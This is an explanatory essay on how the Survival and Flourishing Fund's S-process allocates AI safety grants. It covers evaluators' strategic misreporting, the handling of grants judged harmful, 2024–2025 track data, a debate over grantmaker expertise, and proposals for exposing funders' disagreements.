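An evaluator can also exploit the process. If C pretends to see no value in the shared organisation, D has to fund it alone. The shared organisation then gets about $860,000, C's favourite gets the full $2 million, and D's favourite gets $1.14 million. This gains C's favourite half a million dollars, and anyone reading the curves would think C and D disagreed more than they do. Mowshowitz saw many chances to do this but believed that he and his colleagues had tried to enter honest numbers. An evaluator who broke the spirit of the process would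 also risk getting a smaller budget and not being invited to the next round.

### Evaluators who think a grant does harm

The S-process has more trouble with sign reversal, because it gives evaluators no direct way to count a grant as harmful. Suppose D thinks C's favourite does 6 units of harm per dollar because it is designing a chip off-switch that a government could abuse. C's favourite would get nothing if the software averaged their values, but under the S-process it still gets $1.5 million, as it would if D thought it merely useless.

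In 2021, Mowshowitz warned that the group could easily fund something most of its members thought very harmful, and suggested allowing negative numbers that everyone could see. Evaluators did influence one another by arguing, and many of the organisations that somebody had called harmful received no funding. At first, a single evaluator could also keep a grant off the public list by objecting. The evaluators unanimously gave up that right, partly because an evaluator who didn't object would seem to have approved of the grant.

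The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now lets evaluators object publicly to a grant, which it then marks with an asterisk. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists one such grant, to the Charter Cities Institute. The 2025 list has two, to Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology. No evaluator publicly objected to the 2025 grants for RAND's technology centre or MIRI, although people in AI safety disagree about whether chip controls and a pause would help. Perhaps no evaluator thought those grants harmful, or perhaps those who did objected privately.

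### What the 2024 and 2025 rounds show

In 2024 SFF added two specialised groups of evaluators, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, alongside its Main Track. It also created a simulated evaluator, with its own budget, that uses the average of everyone's curves, so the published results include a small test of what averaging would do.

| Who directed the money | Number of evaluators | 2024 | 2025 | Average per evaluator, 2025 |
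| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 6 | $11.8 million | $15.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.3 million | $14.0 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.3 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average | None | $1.7 million | $3.6 million | |

The simulated average allocated money differently from the real evaluators. In 2025, FAR.AI received $676,000 from the simulated average, nearly three-quarters of its total. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, received $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the simulated average. FAR.AI seems to have been an organisation that many evaluators rated fairly well and few put first, while PIBBSS had at least one strong supporter. Matching pledges complicate the comparison because FAR.AI's evaluation was boosted by a pledge it had accepted, which required it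 to raise four outside dollars for each of SFF's.

Thirty of the 88 grants in 2025, worth $4.5 million, came entirely from one track. Some of the largest grants came almost entirely from one track. The Main Track supplied about 95% of the $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity, and the Freedom Track supplied 97% of the $1.6 million for MIRI. The MIRI figure exaggerates the disagreement, because two of the six Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work there and presumably had to abstain. MIRI had received only $54,000 the year before, so an organisation's grant can depend heavily on who evaluates that year and how much money they have.

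These figures show who funded each organisation, but not everyone who approved of it. A track's evaluators may have valued an organisation highly but given it nothing because other evaluators had already funded it. The curves would show this, but SFF publishes only the amounts. Each evaluator is free to share their own numbers.

After the 2025 round, SFF also used the curves to publish a simulation of what the evaluators would do with $5 million more and with $15 million more. The AI Futures Project, which had received the largest grant, would have got only $20,000 of the extra $5 million. METR would have got $1.21 million of the extra $15 million, more than twice its actual grant. The evaluators therefore seem to have thought that METR could use much more money, while the AI Futures Project already had most of what they wanted to give it. Another donor choosing between the two would learn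 more from the simulation than from the original grant amounts.

### Rating people, not dangers

The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. Its evaluators directed 41% of the money in 2025, up from 17% in 2024 and more than three times the upper end of SFF's estimate. A reader might conclude from this increase that Tallinn had become much more worried about power concentration.

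The grants don't support that conclusion. Many of the Freedom Track's largest grants went to groups such as MIRI, which mostly works on loss of control. Mowshowitz, one of the track's three evaluators, says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he mainly looked for groups helping to ensure that AI doesn't kill everyone. SFF lets evaluators in any track fund any application in the main round, and it acknowledged that in 2025 they funded applications outside their own tracks so often that the tracks meant less. Tallinn evidently trusted the Freedom Track's evaluators with a lot of money, but he used his curves to rate the evaluators, who had their own rankings of the dangers.

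The evaluators' curves don't contain those rankings either. An evaluator might assign a low value to a group that studies coups because they doubt there will be a coup, doubt the group's competence, or think it already has enough money. C and D can therefore see from the S-process that they disagree but not why, and the reason stays out of the record unless they discover it in the meeting. SFF could ask evaluators for separate values under each threat model, but they are already short of time.

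### How much the evaluators know

In 2021 the evaluators met four times, for hours at a time, and each spent many more hours reading applications, but they still couldn't investigate most of the organisations. When they did investigate one, usually a single person spent a few hours on it. Mowshowitz wrote that some six- and seven-figure grants were made after remarkably little investigation. Four years later he still called the process "highly time constrained", though he had again worked well beyond the required hours. He thought it would help to hire staff to research every applicant before the evaluators started.

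Evaluators had little time, so they relied on impressions they already had or on what people they trusted had told them. This favoured familiar organisations, and past grants made further grants more likely. In 2021 most of the money went to organisations that openly identified as part of effective altruism, although SFF has no formal link to that movement. Mowshowitz, an evaluator that year, had trouble getting his criticisms of the movement across to the others, who mostly thought in its terms whether or not they considered themselves members.

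Evaluators also had reason to distort their curves. If an evaluator thought an organisation could use only $200,000, entering that as the limit would usually produce a smaller grant, because the software assumed by default that each dollar was worth less than the one before. Entering $400,000 gave the organisation a better chance of getting the full $200,000. Applicants who could describe plans for spending a lot of money therefore did better, and the recorded values were partly a response to the software.

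The Fairness Track shows how much the choice of evaluators matters. In 2024 nearly two-thirds of its money went to seven recipients that got nothing from the other tracks or the average, including university labs at Brown, Berkeley and Rhode Island. The track's evaluators had found organisations that the others either didn't know or didn't value. But the track's share of the round fell from 12% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, when its largest grant went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Coefficient Giving already funded. The method records disagreement only among the people the funder invites, and in proportion to the money it gives them.

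### Alexander and Muehlhauser

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who was recruiting grantmakers for Coefficient Giving, said that a new one would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, an SFF evaluator, replied that SFF seemed to manage without such people, by hiring community members for a month or two to give millions of dollars to groups that looked good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this worked, grantmaking must be easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. He added that if grantmaking was hard, SFF was doing harm and should stop, and he wanted to know so that he could stop supporting it.

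Muehlhauser explained why good organisations might still need money, and he also questioned how well SFF's evaluators knew the grantees. He wasn't familiar with many of the organisations in the latest batch, but he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some of them, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have chosen them. He also said the new staff would spend most of their time working out what was missing and finding founders to build it, which takes far longer than responding to applications. As far as he knew, nearly all of SFF's grants were responses to applications.

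Both could be right. Part-time evaluators may be good at adding money to established groups but bad at spotting a failing one, and SFF could do good on average while making some grants that Muehlhauser would have avoided. Mowshowitz's own account supports Muehlhauser's point that evaluators lack time. But Muehlhauser didn't name the grantees he doubted, so nobody could check or use his information. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which explanation applied to which applicant. This would be an easy improvement, though some of what Coefficient Giving knows about grantees is private.

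In this exchange, the two men disagreed about how much a grantmaker needs to know, not about which dangers AI poses. That difference alone could lead two funders with identical risk rankings to give to different organisations.

### The 2026 tracks and the inspection prize

For 2026, SFF estimated that it would grant $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million through each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The main round went well beyond those estimates after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor. If each donor states in the S-process how much money to entrust to each evaluator, comparing their figures would show which evaluators' judgement they value differently. That would explain their choices more directly than comparing their grants.

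SFF also planned three separate rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for at least the first two. Each round has its own evaluators, who see only the applications for that theme, so the money can't go to other causes as it did between tracks. A budget for one of these rounds therefore shows priorities more clearly than a budget for the Freedom Track. SFF said it planned the self-enhancement round because people with enhanced intelligence might keep pace with AI that could otherwise replace them.

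Another SFF offer has an even narrower stated purpose. In October 2026 Mowshowitz listed a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another. Such inspections would mainly help a company that wants to slow down but needs to know that its rivals have too. SFF chose this goal itself, rather than leaving the choice to evaluators as it does in the S-process, and left open who will achieve it. People who think cooperation between leading AI companies is dangerous can therefore see exactly what they disagree with.

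### Other ways to expose a dispute

Applicants sometimes publish the reasons funders gave for refusing them, as Jason Green-Lowe did, but funders rarely publish them. Mowshowitz came close in 2021, when he wrote about several of that round's applicants, including some he hadn't funded. He first thought that Ought, a non-profit using language models to assist researchers, was doing harm because it would speed up superficial research more than original thinking. After someone explained that Ought was also testing a theory of how to build aligned AI, he decided it probably did slightly more good than harm and stopped trying to talk others out of funding it. Outsiders can learn from his account what changed his mind, which they couldn't learn from a curve.

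Mowshowitz also saw drawbacks to publishing. Readers may copy an opinion without checking it, applicants may learn to say what evaluators like, and arguments about who deserves money can turn political. His 2025 guide leaves out groups he considers poor choices, so a reader can't tell whether he rejected a missing group or never looked at it.

A funder can also pay outsiders to challenge its assumptions. The Future Fund (2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic views on AI. The largest prizes were for arguments that greatly shifted its estimates of how likely loss of control was, how likely AI was to concentrate power, or when advanced AI would arrive. A contest like this requires the funder to state its own probabilities first, which the S-process never requires. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed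 that November, so the contest is poor evidence of whether such prizes change a funder's grants.

No large AI safety funder seems to have published a paid adversarial review of a particular grant. SFF could do this more easily than most, because its software already identifies the evaluator who values an applicant least. It could pay that evaluator to write the case against each grant of more than $1 million. In 2025, this would have meant eight reviews covering about a third of the money granted.
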